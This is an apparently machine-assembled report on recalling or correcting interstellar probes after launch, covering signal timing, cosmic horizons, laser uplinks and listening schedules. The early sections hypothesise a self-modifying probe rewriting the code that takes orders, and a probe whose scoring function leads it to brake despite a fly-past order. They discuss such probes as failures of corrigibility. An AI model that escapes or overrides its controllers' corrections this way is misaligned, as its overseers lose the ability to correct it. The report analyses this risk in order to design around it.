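# Recalling and correcting interstellar probes after launch

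## What it means to recall or correct a probe

An interstellar probe is an uncrewed craft sent to another star, and nobody has launched one yet. The Voyager spacecraft leave the Solar System at about 0.00006 of the speed of light, and at that rate the nearest star is some 70,000 years away. The figure comes from Tipler (1981), *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a paper that Frank Tipler published in English in 1980. He also cites Hunter's result that a craft with chemical rockets could reach about five times that speed if it swung past Jupiter toward the Sun and fired its engine at its closest point to the Sun. Nuclear propulsion might reach a tenth of the speed of light, which would shorten the trip to less than half a century.

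A self-replicating probe can also build copies of itself from local material. Many writers call such craft von Neumann probes, after John von Neumann, who showed that a machine able to build anything from a stored description could in theory build itself. In Tipler's version, the probe brakes at its target star, finds asteroids or comets, and uses them to make new probes and rocket engines. It sends these to the nearest stars, where they do the same. He estimated that exploring the whole Galaxy would take 300 million years with the rockets of his day, or 4 million years if probes flew at 5% of the speed of light between stars five light-years apart and each needed a century to reproduce. The scheme is attractive because the sender would pay only for the first few craft, about three billion dollars by his estimate, but the sender would also have no part in any later launch.

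### Why probes must decide for themselves

Light takes 4.3 years to travel between Earth and Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, so a probe there would wait almost nine years for an answer to a question. *Xenology*, a survey of the scientific study of extraterrestrial life, describes an imagined probe that beams pictures home as it nears a planet. By the time Earth receives them, the probe has finished its survey and gone on to the other stars of the system, and its own circuits have had to interpret everything its sensors collected. Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's design study of the 1970s, also assumed that the craft would operate without intervention from Earth, repairing itself and flying past Barnard's Star.

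How much a probe must decide for itself depends on its task. Space systems engineer Andreas Hein and novelist Stephen Baxter divided probes into four types by objective, according to Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019). A "Founder" probe prepares a place for later settlement. A "Philosopher" probe explores without a fixed programme. It forms and tests hypotheses, copes with surprises, and may use local resources to manufacture what it needs, including more probes. Hein and Baxter considered a Gödel machine for this type of probe. A Gödel machine is a program that changes its own code when it finds a proof that the change would benefit the mission. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the function that scores its results, and could set its own goals.

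A probe that can change any part of itself could change the part that takes orders. The freedom that lets it cope at a distance can therefore also let it drift out of its makers' control. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) describes a similar tension in engineering terms. A self-replicating probe needs a capable artificial intelligence to function at all, but its makers must still constrain that intelligence so that it does no harm.

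### Recall, correction and the six conditions

In this report, home is the place where a probe's journey starts and its orders come from, usually the Solar System. The controller is the person, institution or machine entitled to give those orders. A correction is an order that changes the probe's software, rules or goals while the mission continues.

A recall is an order to end or abandon the mission. A return journey is the rarest form of recall because it needs so much fuel. Tipler, replying to readers in the March 1982 *Physics Today* letters headed *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, estimated that a slow chemical probe leaving from the outer Solar System would need a launch mass 10,000 times its payload, with a factor of 100 to get up to speed and another 100 to brake. A probe that had to fly home and stop there would need both factors again, for a launch mass 100 million times its payload.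 A self-replicating probe might refuel at its destination. For any other probe, recall in practice means shutdown or a change of course.

An order sent after a launch does its work only if six things are true of it:

1. It arrives in time, before the event that it is meant to prevent.
2. The probe hears it.
3. It is genuine: it comes from the claimed sender and nobody has altered it.
4. The sender is the rightful controller.
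5. The probe can still carry it out.
6. The probe obeys.

In a hypothetical mission, a space agency launches Heron, a self-replicating probe, at a tenth of the speed of light toward a star ten light-years away. Heron is due to arrive after a century, mine an asteroid and build its first copies. In year 60, astronomers find signs of life in the target system, and the agency orders Heron to leave its braking engine off and fly past. Heron is six light-years away when the agency sends the order, which reaches it six years and eight months later, 33 years before it is due to arrive. The agency receives Heron's acknowledgement in year 73.

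A change to a single fact can make the recall fail, even if everything else works. If the astronomers make their discovery in year 95, the order arrives in year 105, when Heron has already been mining for five years. The order had to be sent by year 90. Even if it is sent in time, Heron will miss it if it turns on its receiver for only one week a year to save power and the order arrives in a different week. Heron could also receive the whole message and discard it because the agency has lost the secret key that authenticates its orders, and without that key a forger could have written the same text.

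The fourth condition can fail even when the key is safe. Suppose the agency has split into two successors, each with a copy of the key. One sends the recall, the other cancels it a month later, and Heron has no way to determine which is entitled to decide. The fifth condition fails if the engineers tied the braking engine to a hardware timer that no software can reach. Even if everything else holds, the program that chooses Heron's actions can cause a failure. If it scores plans by the number of star systems surveyed, it may rank flying past below stopping, and Heron will then brake.

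Artificial intelligence researchers call the sixth condition corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by its controller and does nothing to obstruct either. Corrigibility is a disposition, so a probe may lack it even if it understands an order perfectly and can carry it out.

An order succeeds only if all six conditions hold. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the order would succeed 53% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, because strengthening one condition can weaken another. A probe that accepts only orders with five signatures is harder to fool than one that needs a single signature, but the agency is more likely to lose control of it if two or three signatories have died. The third and fourth conditions must also make some orders fail, because a thief could stop Heron through the same channel the agency would use.

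If year 73 passes without an acknowledgement, the operators at home learn very little, because a failure at almost any point in the chain could explain the silence. If the order was to shut down, success could also explain it, unless Heron was designed to report before switching itself off.

### Where the worry came from

Concern about runaway probes grew out of an argument about aliens. Tipler reasoned that one civilization with self-replicating probes would have filled the Galaxy long ago, that nobody has seen such probes, and that no such civilization therefore exists. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build them. A copying error might turn the probes against their makers or remove the limit on their numbers, until they had converted the matter of the Galaxy into more probes. Tipler had already addressed this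 objection in the paper they were attacking, as Wiley points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). He conceded the danger but held that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions that prevent a faulty copy from reproducing. Wiley adds that exploring the Galaxy takes around 100 billion acts of copying, one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. This comparison assumes that copying a spacecraft goes wrong no more often than copying a cell, and nobody has built a self-replicating spacecraft to test that. *Self replicating probes in SETI* (2022), which reviews the debate four decades later, concludes that it had no clear winner.

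Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had warned of mutation in the same *Physics Today* letters, a year before Sagan and Newman's reply. He wrote that cosmic rays would alter the machines in flight, and that a society that launched them anyway would have to exert some control, which he took to mean keeping them within a few hundred parsecs of home. Three hundred parsecs is nearly a thousand light-years, so a message and its reply would take about two thousand years. The probes must therefore already carry whatever keeps them inside that boundary when they leave.

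Alex Ellery, an engineer who works on self-replicating machines, has since designed a limit of roughly this kind, described in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. He based it on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. Each machine stores its building instructions in a row of memory cells, with blank cells in front. The copying device starts one cell further along each time, so every generation inherits one fewer blank cell. Once the blank cells are gone, the next copy loses part of the instructions. The designer sets the number of generations by choosing the number of blank cells.

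With Tipler's spacing of five light-years between stars, a tail of about 200 cells would keep the probes inside Benford's boundary, provided that each copy flew only to a neighbouring star. It would do less to prevent crowding, since machines that stayed in one system and kept doubling would pass 100 billion in 37 generations if the raw material lasted. A fixed limit has the advantage of needing no message from home, but it restrains only what its designers thought of before launch, so it would not help a civilization that changed its mind in year 60.

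Tipler assumed that home could still communicate with a probe after it reached another star. In his paper, he described a probe that would found a colony of its makers' species by synthesizing a fertilized egg cell. If the genetic data would overload the probe's memory, home could send them by microwave when the work was about to begin, or after the probe had built itself more storage. He also described the target system's resources as being at the disposal of the species that "controls" the machine. The egg-cell example assumes that the probe accepts the data, so it doesn't address the harder conditions, that a message is genuine and that the probe obeys it. David Darling's online encyclopedia goes further, suggesting that the makers could reprogram a distant probe to build faster engines for the next generation as technology at home advanced. The same link could also carry an order to stop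 building engines.

The physicist Jay Olson, by contrast, treated a launch as irrevocable. In *Capturing the cosmos*, an essay published in Aeon in January 2024, he wrote in a parenthesis that "it's no good changing your mind after the launch!" Mind Matters' *Will the Driving Force for Space Exploration Be a Religious Cult?* soon quoted the line. Olson was explaining why the sponsors of a cosmic expansion would want near-certainty in their philosophy before they acted, and why that might push them toward the habits of a cult. He gave no separate argument that a change of mind after launch would come too late.

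One of his own examples suggests that it need not. He compares a probe travelling at half the speed of light with a rival's probe one percentage point faster, and finds that the faster one reaches the nearest large galaxy 100,000 years sooner, even if it starts a thousand years later. The slower probe needs about five million years for the trip and a radio signal needs half that, so an order could leave home two million years after the launch and still arrive first.

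Other parts of the essay give the claim more support. Olson notes that with fast probes, seven out of eight of the galaxies they reach could never get a message back to the Milky Way, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of contact. The senders would never learn what an order to such a galaxy had achieved. Wiley makes the related point that, over shorter distances, self-replicating probes can continue their mission after the society that built them has died, in which case there may be no controller left to regret anything. Olson's sentence may therefore be true of some launches and false of others. The following sections test it against the six conditions, beginning with whether the order can arrive in time.

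## When a light-speed order can overtake a probe

Suppose a probe flies away from home at a steady fraction β of the speed of light, and its operators send an order T years after launch. By then the probe is βT light-years away. Each year the order covers one light-year and the probe covers β light-years, so the gap shrinks by 1 − β light-years a year and closes after βT/(1−β) years. Adding the initial T years, the order reaches the probe T/(1−β) years after launch, βT/(1−β) light-years from home.

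Because a probe always travels slower than light (β < 1), a light-speed order would eventually overtake it if space did not expand, however late the order was sent. The table gives the results for an order sent ten years after launch.

| Probe's speed | Order arrives (years after launch) | Distance from home (light-years) | Probe's own clock (years) | Reply reaches home (years after launch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
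| 0.1c | 11 | 1.1 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5c | 20 | 10 | 17 | 30 |
| 0.9c | 100 | 90 | 44 | 190 |
| 0.99c | 1,000 | 990 | 141 | 1,990 |

Increasing a probe's speed by a tenth, from 0.9c to 0.99c, means a light-speed order takes ten times as long to catch it. These figures assume that the probe reaches full speed immediately and that people at home can aim a strong enough beam at it.

Because of relativity, the probe's clock runs slow by a factor of √(1−β²). When an order sent T years after launch reaches the probe, that clock reads T√((1+β)/(1−β)) years. If the probe travels at 0.99c and the order is sent after 10 years, 1,000 years have passed at home when it arrives, but only 141 on the probe. Engineers who fit a probe with a timer therefore have to decide whether it counts home years or probe years. A timer set to 200 probe years would still be running when this order arrived.

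### The last useful day to send an order

An order that reaches a probe is still too late if the event it was meant to prevent has already happened. A probe travelling at a fraction β of light speed reaches a star D light-years away D/β years after launch, and an order takes D years to get there. To arrive before the probe does, the order must therefore be sent less than D/β − D, or D(1/β − 1), years after launch. Heron's deadline is year 90 because its target is ten light-years away and it travels at 0.1c.

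Proxima Centauri is 4.24 light-years away, according to the magazine Lightspeed. A probe travelling at 0.2c takes 21 years to get there, and a light-speed order sent from Earth in the first 17 years will reach it before it arrives. At 0.99c the flight takes a little over four years, and the order must be sent within about 16 days of launch.

The window for recalling a probe grows in proportion to the distance it has to travel. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so even if a probe travelled there at 0.99c, its senders would have about 25,000 years after launch to send an order that reaches it before it arrives. Olson's remark that a change of mind after launch is no good is nearly true for a very fast probe sent to a neighbouring star, but as far as timing goes, it is wrong for the same probe sent to another galaxy.

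Home must send its order at least D years before the act it wants to prevent, which may come well after arrival. The engineer Robert Freitas published a detailed design for a self-replicating probe in 1980. The probe would need 500 years to reproduce, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013, *Eternity in six hours*). If it flew to Proxima at 0.99c, home would have 16 days after launch to send an order preventing its arrival, and 500 years to send one preventing its first offspring from leaving.

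Braking also gives an order more time to catch up. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg cites an estimate that a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between stars, could slow a probe from 0.99c to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. If the speed fell steadily, the probe would cover about 100 light-years in that time, and an order behind it would gain about 100 light-years on it. This helps an order to shut down on arrival, but not an order to leave the sail furled and fly past, which has to reach the probe before braking starts.

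### Waiting for news of a fault

These deadlines apply when controllers at home change their minds for their own reasons. If the reason is a fault on the probe, they must first learn of it. Suppose the fault occurs t years after launch, when the probe is βt light-years away. The news reaches home t(1+β) years after launch. If the controllers reply at once, that is the lead time T, and the correction reaches the probe t(1+β)/(1−β) years after launch.

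At 0.2c the factor (1+β)/(1−β) is 1.5, so the correction for a fault in year 10 reaches the probe in year 15. At 0.99c the factor is 199, and the correction arrives in year 1,990. The ratio is the same on the probe's clock, because time dilation shortens both times since launch in the same proportion.

A correction can reach the probe before it arrives only if the fault occurs within the first (1−β)/(1+β) of the trip. That is the first two-thirds of the trip at 0.2c, the first third at 0.5c and the first half of one per cent at 0.99c. On the 0.99c flight to Proxima, the fault must occur within about eight days of launch. Home has 16 days to send a recall it decides on itself, but the window for a correction is shorter because news of the fault must first travel home.

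In practice, engineers will need time to work out what went wrong, test a remedy and get approval. Each year they spend on this delays the correction's arrival at the probe by 1/(1−β) years, which is 1.25 years at 0.2c and 100 years at 0.99c. Some faults will also go unreported, such as a dead transmitter or an error that the probe's own checks don't detect.

Once the probe has stopped at its target, the delay no longer grows. A question and its answer take 2D years, however fast the probe flew there.

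### Chasing a population that stops to build

Self-replicating probes have to stop at each star to build the next generation, which slows the expansion. If each hop covers d light-years at speed v and each stop lasts s years, the settlement front, or outer edge of the settled region, advances at d/(d/v + s). Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues derive this formula for a region with plenty of stars in range in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019). With hops of 5 light-years at 0.1c and stops of 500 years, a generation takes 550 years and the front moves at about 0.009c, less than a tenth of the probes' speed.

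In *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, the mathematician Martin Barlow (2012) uses the same formula for a very different scheme. His probes fly at only 0.01c, but in hops of 100 light-years with stops of 1,000 years, and this front also moves at 0.009c. Barlow's probes spend ten-elevenths of their time in flight, whereas probes in the first population spend that share of their time in star systems. A controller's order will therefore usually reach a probe in the first population while it is stationary in a known place.

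The figure of 0.009c for the 5-light-year hops is probably too high, because it assumes that an unsettled star always lies at the limit of the probe's range. If probes chose at random among the stars in range, the average trip would cover three-quarters of that distance, and the front would move at about 0.007c, according to the formula from Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues for this case. Probes with a short range might also find no unsettled star within reach, and would then have to wait for the stars' own motions to bring one closer. In a simulation that Jones published in 1978, where population growth drove the launches, the front moved at 6% of the ships' speed.

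A light-speed order soon catches a front this slow. If a civilization changes its mind 10,000 years after the first launch, its order reaches the outermost probes about 92 years later, at a distance of about 92 light-years. But an order sent ten times later has to stop about a thousand times as many probes. With the star density that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues use, 0.0023 per cubic light-year, the front encloses about seven stars when an order sent after 1,000 years reaches it, and about 7,400 when the order is sent after 10,000 years.

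If each probe had a 99.9% chance of stopping, all seven probes would probably stop, but about seven out of 7,400 would carry on, and any one of those could restart the expansion. Barlow proposes passing instructions down a family tree, in which each settled system takes orders from the system that sent its probe. Messages would then travel at most about 100 light-years at a time, but a failed relay could cut off all the systems descended from it.

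Armstrong and Sandberg would skip most of the stops. They argue that, apart from the risk of hitting dust, a distant galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one, though it takes longer, so a civilization should launch straight at every target. Two or three stages would then be enough to reach every reachable star. Without stops, the front moves at the full speed of its probes, and the long delays in the table return. Armstrong and Sandberg nevertheless expect such an expansion to be easier to control centrally, because the colonies have little chance to drift from the original plan in so few generations. That control depends on a design fixed before launch. A civilization that later found a mistake in the design would have fewer generations to correct, but much more trouble reaching them in time.

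### When the expansion of the universe ends the chase

Over distances of billions of light-years, T/(1−β) no longer holds, because the space between galaxies is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. A signal sent today can reach only the galaxies within a certain distance, however long it travels. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light-years and calls the region within it the affectable universe. Cosmologists call the region's boundary the event horizon. An encyclopedia chapter, *The Expanding Universe* (2025), places this boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, so light now reaching Earth from galaxies at that distance has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

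As astronomers usually define recession speed, galaxies recede at the speed of light at a distance of about 14.4 billion light-years. This is well inside the horizon, and a signal sent now can still reach some galaxies that recede faster. Pössel (2019), in *Cosmic event horizons and the light-speed limit for relative radial motion*, shows that another definition of relative speed does place the horizon where galaxies recede at the speed of light, so that light can't catch them. This definition carries the velocity of one object through curved spacetime to the other before comparing them.

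This report makes its own estimate of how late home can send an order and still catch an intergalactic probe. For simplicity, it assumes a universe that contains only dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration of the universe's expansion. In such a universe, all large distances grow as exp(Ht), where H is a constant expansion rate. The calculation uses comoving distance, which divides out the expansion so that galaxies keep fixed positions.

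Light that leaves home at time T can cover a comoving distance of at most exp(−HT)/H, in units where the speed of light is 1. A coasting probe covers less than light does, and it also slows down, because the expansion reduces its momentum as it flies. Adding up its progress over unlimited time gives a maximum of (1−√(1−β²))/(βH). The order can overtake the probe if light's limit is the larger of the two:

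exp(−HT) > (1−√(1−β²))/β

Ord finds that the horizon will eventually settle at a distance of 17.3 billion light-years, which puts 1/H near 17 billion years. At that value, new orders can reach a probe launched at 0.5c if they are sent within about 22 billion years of launch. This window shrinks towards zero as the launch speed approaches that of light, falling to about 2.4 billion years at 0.99c and about 240 million at 0.9999c.

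Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far probes could coast in a universe that contains matter and radiation as well as dark energy. For launch speeds of 50%, 80% and 99% of the speed of light, they found ranges of 1.24, 2.33 and 4.09 billion parsecs, or about 4.0, 7.6 and 13.3 billion light-years. The dark-energy-only model gives ranges 11 to 13% longer, so it should be adequate for a rough estimate.

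Ord also considers craft that keep their speed up, by constant thrust or by stopping and accelerating again. A craft that holds a fraction β of the speed of light can reach β times as far as light can. Such craft are also harder to recall, because in the simplified model an order catches one only if exp(−HT) exceeds β. The next table gives distances in billions of light-years and times in billions of years.

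| Speed | Coasting range (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Range at constant speed (Ord) | Window for recall, coasting | Window for recall, constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.0 | 8.3 | 22 | 12 |
| 0.8c | 7.6 | 13.2 | 12 | 3.8 |
| 0.99c | 13.3 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 0.17 |

These windows mark only when an order can still be sent and eventually catch up. An order sent near the end of a window would take many times the present age of the universe to arrive, and its wavelength might have stretched too far for any receiver to detect. The deadline for keeping a probe out of a particular galaxy comes much sooner, and it is the one to plan for if a civilization decides within a few million years.

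An order can reach a probe that is too far away for its reply to get back. According to Ord, nothing that leaves now can travel farther than half the radius of the affectable universe and still return, even at the speed of light. Half the radius encloses an eighth of the volume, which agrees with Olson's figure that seven in eight galaxies could never reply.

All of this depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate. An introductory text, *The expanding universe* (2017), contrasts an exponentially expanding universe with one that contains only matter and has no event horizon. In a matter-only universe, light eventually covers any distance, so an order could overtake a coasting probe however late the order was sent. Ord warns that his limits may not apply if dark energy does not behave as the standard model assumes.

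### Slower flight, waiting stops and the race for territory

A designer who wants to keep recall possible can make the probe fly more slowly or make it wait at its target before it does anything irreversible. If both methods delay the irreversible act to the same date, they give people at home the same extra time to send a recall. Suppose a probe flies to Proxima at 0.99c and then waits eight and a half years, long enough for its arrival report to reach home and an answer to return. It acts almost 13 years after launch, and so does a probe that flies at a third of the speed of light and acts on arrival. In both cases, people at home have eight and a half years after launch to send a recall.

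If the probe waits, people at home can see its close-up survey of the planets before deciding. A slow probe takes less energy to launch. In the MIRI interview, Sandberg puts the energy needed at 0.5% of the probe's rest-mass energy for 0.1c, 15% for 0.5c, and several times the rest-mass energy for 0.99c. Dust also does less damage to slow probes. He thinks a leisurely pace might be acceptable for settling nearby space, provided nobody is competing or trying to outrun the expansion of the universe.

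In Barlow's plan, a probe that finds a planet with complex life would report home, then either do nothing until instructions arrive or build its factory, explore and then wait. A stricter designer could require permission from home at every star. In the population with 5-light-year hops, an exchange with home would take ten years at the first stop and 2,000 years at a distance of 1,000 light-years. If probes had to wait for the answer before building, the front would take about 310,000 years to get that far, instead of 110,000. Crossing 50,000 light-years would take about 500 million years instead of 5.5 million.

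Barlow's second option suggests a rule that would cause less delay. If a probe may build while it waits, and needs consent only to launch the next generation, waiting adds no delay within 250 light-years of home, because building takes 500 years anyway. Farther out, the probe could request consent from the neighbouring system that launched it, which takes only ten years, but the decision would no longer be made at home. The designer also has to decide what the probe does if no answer comes.

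For expansion between galaxies, by Ord's figures, waiting loses far fewer galaxies than flying slowly. A delay of a million years puts only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and 100 million years about 2%. But the reachable volume grows with the cube of the probes' speed, so a civilization limited to 0.1c could reach only a thousandth of the matter that it could reach at close to the speed of light. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in five billion. By that reckoning, a civilization should think for a long time before launch and then send fast probes that stop and wait at their destination.

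The calculation changes if somebody else may get there first. The economist Robin Hanson models such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumes that an unclaimed star system belongs to whoever arrives first, since property rights would be hard to enforce against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. If colonists differ in their values and each colony decides for itself, those with the highest sustainable average speed, including stops, eventually hold the frontier. They stop to gather resources for the next launch, but only for as long as this raises their average speed. If one lineage in the 5-light-year example added a wait of 100 years at every star, its front would slow from 0.0091c to 0.0077c. A rival without the wait would be 20,000 years ahead after 1,000 light-years and would claim the stars before the more cautious lineage arrived.

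Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this kind of selection needs many generations of short hops. With only one or two steps between the original culture and its farthest colonies, reckless lineages have little chance to take over. This weakens Hanson's evolutionary argument, but their paper also describes a race to colonize that doesn't depend on evolution. Civilizations that would be content to leave the universe alone might still hurry to occupy it for fear that others would do so first. A ruling group might also send "police probes" everywhere in advance, because dissidents could leave so fast that no craft sent after them would catch up. A radio message could still reach many of those dissidents, but they would have no reason to obey it.

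In a later essay by Hanson (2008), how future colonists behave depends on how strongly they coordinate. Whether waiting stops work also depends on coordination. They delay the probes but keep recall possible if everyone who launches probes accepts them, whereas a launcher that adopts them alone loses unclaimed systems to faster rivals, whose probes may have no such stops.

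## Getting an order heard across light-years

An order sent in time can still fail the second condition, because the probe may never receive it. The beam spreads as it travels, so only a tiny part of it reaches the probe's receiver. Operators also have to aim the beam at a craft whose last report is years old.

### From the laser to the receiver

A laser of power P emits Pλ/hc photons a second, where λ is the wavelength, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. Diffraction spreads light as it leaves any opening. For an aperture of diameter D, it gives the beam a half-angle of about 1.22λ/D radians, so at a distance L the beam fills a disc of radius 1.22λL/D. A receiver of area A catches its share of that disc:

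photons per second = (Pλ/hc) × A / π(1.22λL/D)²

Suppose Heron has reached its target, ten light-years away, and controllers at home send it an order with a 1-megawatt laser at a wavelength of 1 micrometre, through a 10-metre aperture. The laser emits about 5 × 10²⁴ photons a second. At Heron, the beam has a radius of about 0.08 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and a one-square-metre receiver collects about 12,000 photons a second. The formula treats the light as evenly spread across the beam. A real beam is nearly four times brighter at its centre, but imperfect optics and detectors waste some of the light.

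The data rate then depends on how many photons each bit needs. One photon can carry several bits if the sender and receiver agree on a set of time slots and the sender encodes the bits in the choice of slot. Messerschmitt, Lubin and Morrison (2020), in *Technological Challenges in Low-mass Interstellar Probe Communication*, cite a demonstration of 13 bits per photon. At a more cautious ten photons per bit, and with nine photons in ten lost inside the receiver, Heron would still receive 120 bits a second. An order of 1,000 bytes, including its digital signature, would take a little over a minute.

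Sunlight makes this harder because, seen from Heron, the laser is almost in front of the Sun. The same receiver collects about nine million photons of sunlight a second in a one-nanometre band around the laser's wavelength. A filter about a thousandth of a nanometre wide would cut the sunlight to roughly the strength of the laser. Home could also concentrate the laser's energy into a thousand pulses a second, each a nanosecond long. Each pulse would need a peak power of a terawatt and would deliver 12 photons, while sunlight through a one-nanometre filter delivers about one photon every 100 nanoseconds.

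If the probe is still flying away, it receives the light at a frequency lowered by a factor of √((1−β)/(1+β)). At 0.1c the factor is 0.90, and the 1-micrometre light arrives at 1.11 micrometres. At 0.99c the factor is 0.07, and the light arrives at 14 micrometres, a wavelength at which a room-temperature receiver itself glows brightly. The photons arrive less often by the same factor, but each bit lasts proportionally longer, so the number of photons per bit doesn't change.

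The narrower the filter, the more precisely the sender must know the probe's speed. An error of about 300 metres a second shifts the wavelength by a thousandth of a nanometre. Earth orbits the Sun at a hundred times that speed, so a transmitter on Earth would have to adjust its wavelength through the year.

### Finding the probe

Ten times the power delivers ten times as many photons to the probe, but only if the beam hits it. The beam in the example is so narrow that sweeping the whole sky would take about 270 trillion positions, or more than eight million years at one second per position.

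Home would normally aim its beam along the probe's planned course. But Heron recedes at 30,000 kilometres a second during its cruise, and a sideways drift of less than four metres a second would carry it out of the beam. The target star moves too. If it drifts across the line of sight at 30 kilometres a second, it covers about 126 AU between when its light leaves for home and when the order arrives. To keep the beam on target, home needs to know the star's sideways speed to within about 18 metres a second.

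Even then, Heron could be anywhere in the target system. If it is mining an asteroid within 3 AU of the star, the search area holds about 1,500 beam positions. Home can sweep them one by one, or widen the beam to cover them all, which delivers about eight photons a second to each square metre of receiver. The average number of photons is the same either way, but sweeping gives the probe short, bright signals that it might miss while dormant, whereas widening gives it a continuous signal that is harder to pick out from the sunlight.

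Greater distances need a much larger transmitter. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send gram-scale craft to nearby stars, proposed a 100-gigawatt launch laser with a 10-kilometre aperture. It could accelerate one gram to 20% of the speed of light, according to *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (2017), part of a series by the astronomer Michael Hippke. The table compares the smaller laser with one on that scale, both at a wavelength of 1 micrometre and with a one-square-metre receiver.

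| Distance (light-years) | 1 MW, 10 m: photons | 1 MW, 10 m: beam radius | 100 GW, 10 km: photons | 100 GW, 10 km: beam radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 a second | 0.08 AU | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ a second | 11,500 km |
| 1,000 | 1.2 a second | 8 AU | 1.2 × 10¹¹ a second | 1.2 million km |
| 2.5 million | one in 60 days | 0.3 light-years | 19,000 a second | 19 AU |

A civilization that launches probes by laser has a transmitter that could reach the nearest large galaxy. To signal one of Olson's intergalactic probes at that distance, it would have to predict the probe's position more than two million years ahead, to within about 19 AU. At shorter distances the beam is too narrow. At ten light-years it is less than twice as wide as the Earth, so the operators would have to widen it.

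### Voyager's uplink in late 2026

Voyager 1 passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026, according to YubaNet's *NASA's Voyager 1 Makes History Reaching One Light-Day from Earth* (2026), which reprints the announcement by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). A command now takes 24 hours to reach the probe, and a reply takes another 24. Proxima Centauri is about 1,550 times as far away.

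Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications* describes the uplink to Voyager, in which a 20-kilowatt radio transmitter feeds a 70-metre dish and the spacecraft receives 16 bits a second through a 3.66-metre dish. The gains of the two dishes imply that Voyager 1 receives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts at one light-day. That is still more than a million radio photons per bit, but each photon carries so little energy that thermal noise swamps small numbers of them. A link that could barely carry 16 bits a second at Voyager's present distance would carry about one bit every ten days at ten light-years.

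Voyager's operators also depend on very few transmitters. NASA's Deep Space Network has three 70-metre dishes, in California, Spain and Australia. As of March 2023, the first two sent commands at 20 kilowatts in Voyager's frequency band and the Australian one at up to 100 kilowatts, according to JPL's *Command Service* (2023). Each can command one spacecraft at a time, and the Spanish dish may transmit at these frequencies only to the Voyagers, under a special agreement with the national regulator. Voyager 2 is too far south for the northern dishes, so nobody could command it when the Australian dish went offline, SciTechDaily reported. Voyager's flight team shrank from about 300 people in 1989 to 10 in 2002. Heron's agency would have to keep its transmitter and staff for at least 60 years before sending the recall.

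The spacecraft must also point its antenna at Earth. Voyager carries a second, wide-angle antenna for emergencies, but it became too weak for the distance in the 1980s, so the main dish must now face Earth to receive commands. The signal must also be at the right frequency. Since a fault in 1978, Voyager 2's receiver has responded only to signals within 100 hertz of its natural frequency, and a quarter-degree change in its temperature shifts that frequency by about 100 hertz. Ludwig and Taylor report that operators search for the right frequency about twice a week, and may send no commands for up to three days after a change that warms or cools the craft.

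Since 14 November, Voyager 1 has sent its carrier signal, the radio wave that normally conveys data, but no data. Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, reported that NASA was still diagnosing the fault on 27 November. An interstellar probe with the same fault might receive an order but have no ordinary way to report what it had done.

### Whether a small probe could listen

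The published designs for gram-scale probes concentrate on sending pictures back to Earth. In *Challenges in Scientific Data Communication from Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2018), Messerschmitt, Lubin and Morrison expect any uplink to operate only briefly and near Earth, for tasks such as setting the transmitter's wavelength and correcting the course. Parkin's *A Starshot Communication Downlink* is about the link from probe to Earth. A probe built on those assumptions might have no working receiver a few light-years out.

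Voyager's receiver and command decoder together draw about ten watts, and its antenna assembly weighs 53 kilograms. A gram-scale craft would need entirely different equipment, but a small detector could collect enough light. If operators spread the beam of a Starshot-sized laser to a radius of 0.08 AU at the probe, a detector of one square centimetre would still receive about 120,000 photons a second. A silicon detector of that size, a tenth of a millimetre thick, would weigh about 23 milligrams, or 2% of a one-gram craft.

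Energy is a bigger problem. A receiver that drew only a milliwatt for 20 years would use about 630 kilojoules, which would take some 700 grams of lithium batteries. If it ran for one second a day, it would need about seven joules, or eight milligrams of battery, plus the energy for the clock that switched it on. A tiny probe could therefore listen only briefly, at times fixed in advance.

The smallest probes may also have the least need for a recall, since a one-gram craft that flies past a star and can't brake or build anything would do little that a recall could prevent. Heron has to carry a braking engine and mining equipment, so a one-square-metre telescope would add little to its mass. A very small craft that could still start building when it arrived would be the difficult case.

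### Listening schedules

Heron's receiver is on for one week a year by Heron's own clock, so the sender has to calculate when that week falls. When the order sent in year 60 arrives, time dilation has put Heron's clock 122 days behind clocks at home, and a sender who ignored this would miss the week by months.

Repeating the order until it has covered a full cycle is safer. Heron's motion stretches the transmission, so about 11 months of sending fill a whole year on Heron's clock. With the 1-megawatt laser, this uses energy equal to about 6% of the kinetic energy of a one-kilogram craft at 0.1c, which is small compared with the energy needed for the launch.

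The schedule also limits how long the laser can point at each position when operators at home aren't sure where Heron is. To cover all 1,500 positions in the target system during one listening week, it must spend less than seven minutes on each. That is long enough for the one-minute order but not for a long software update. Once Heron has reached an asteroid and built a power supply, it could leave its receiver on continuously.

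### Using a star as a lens

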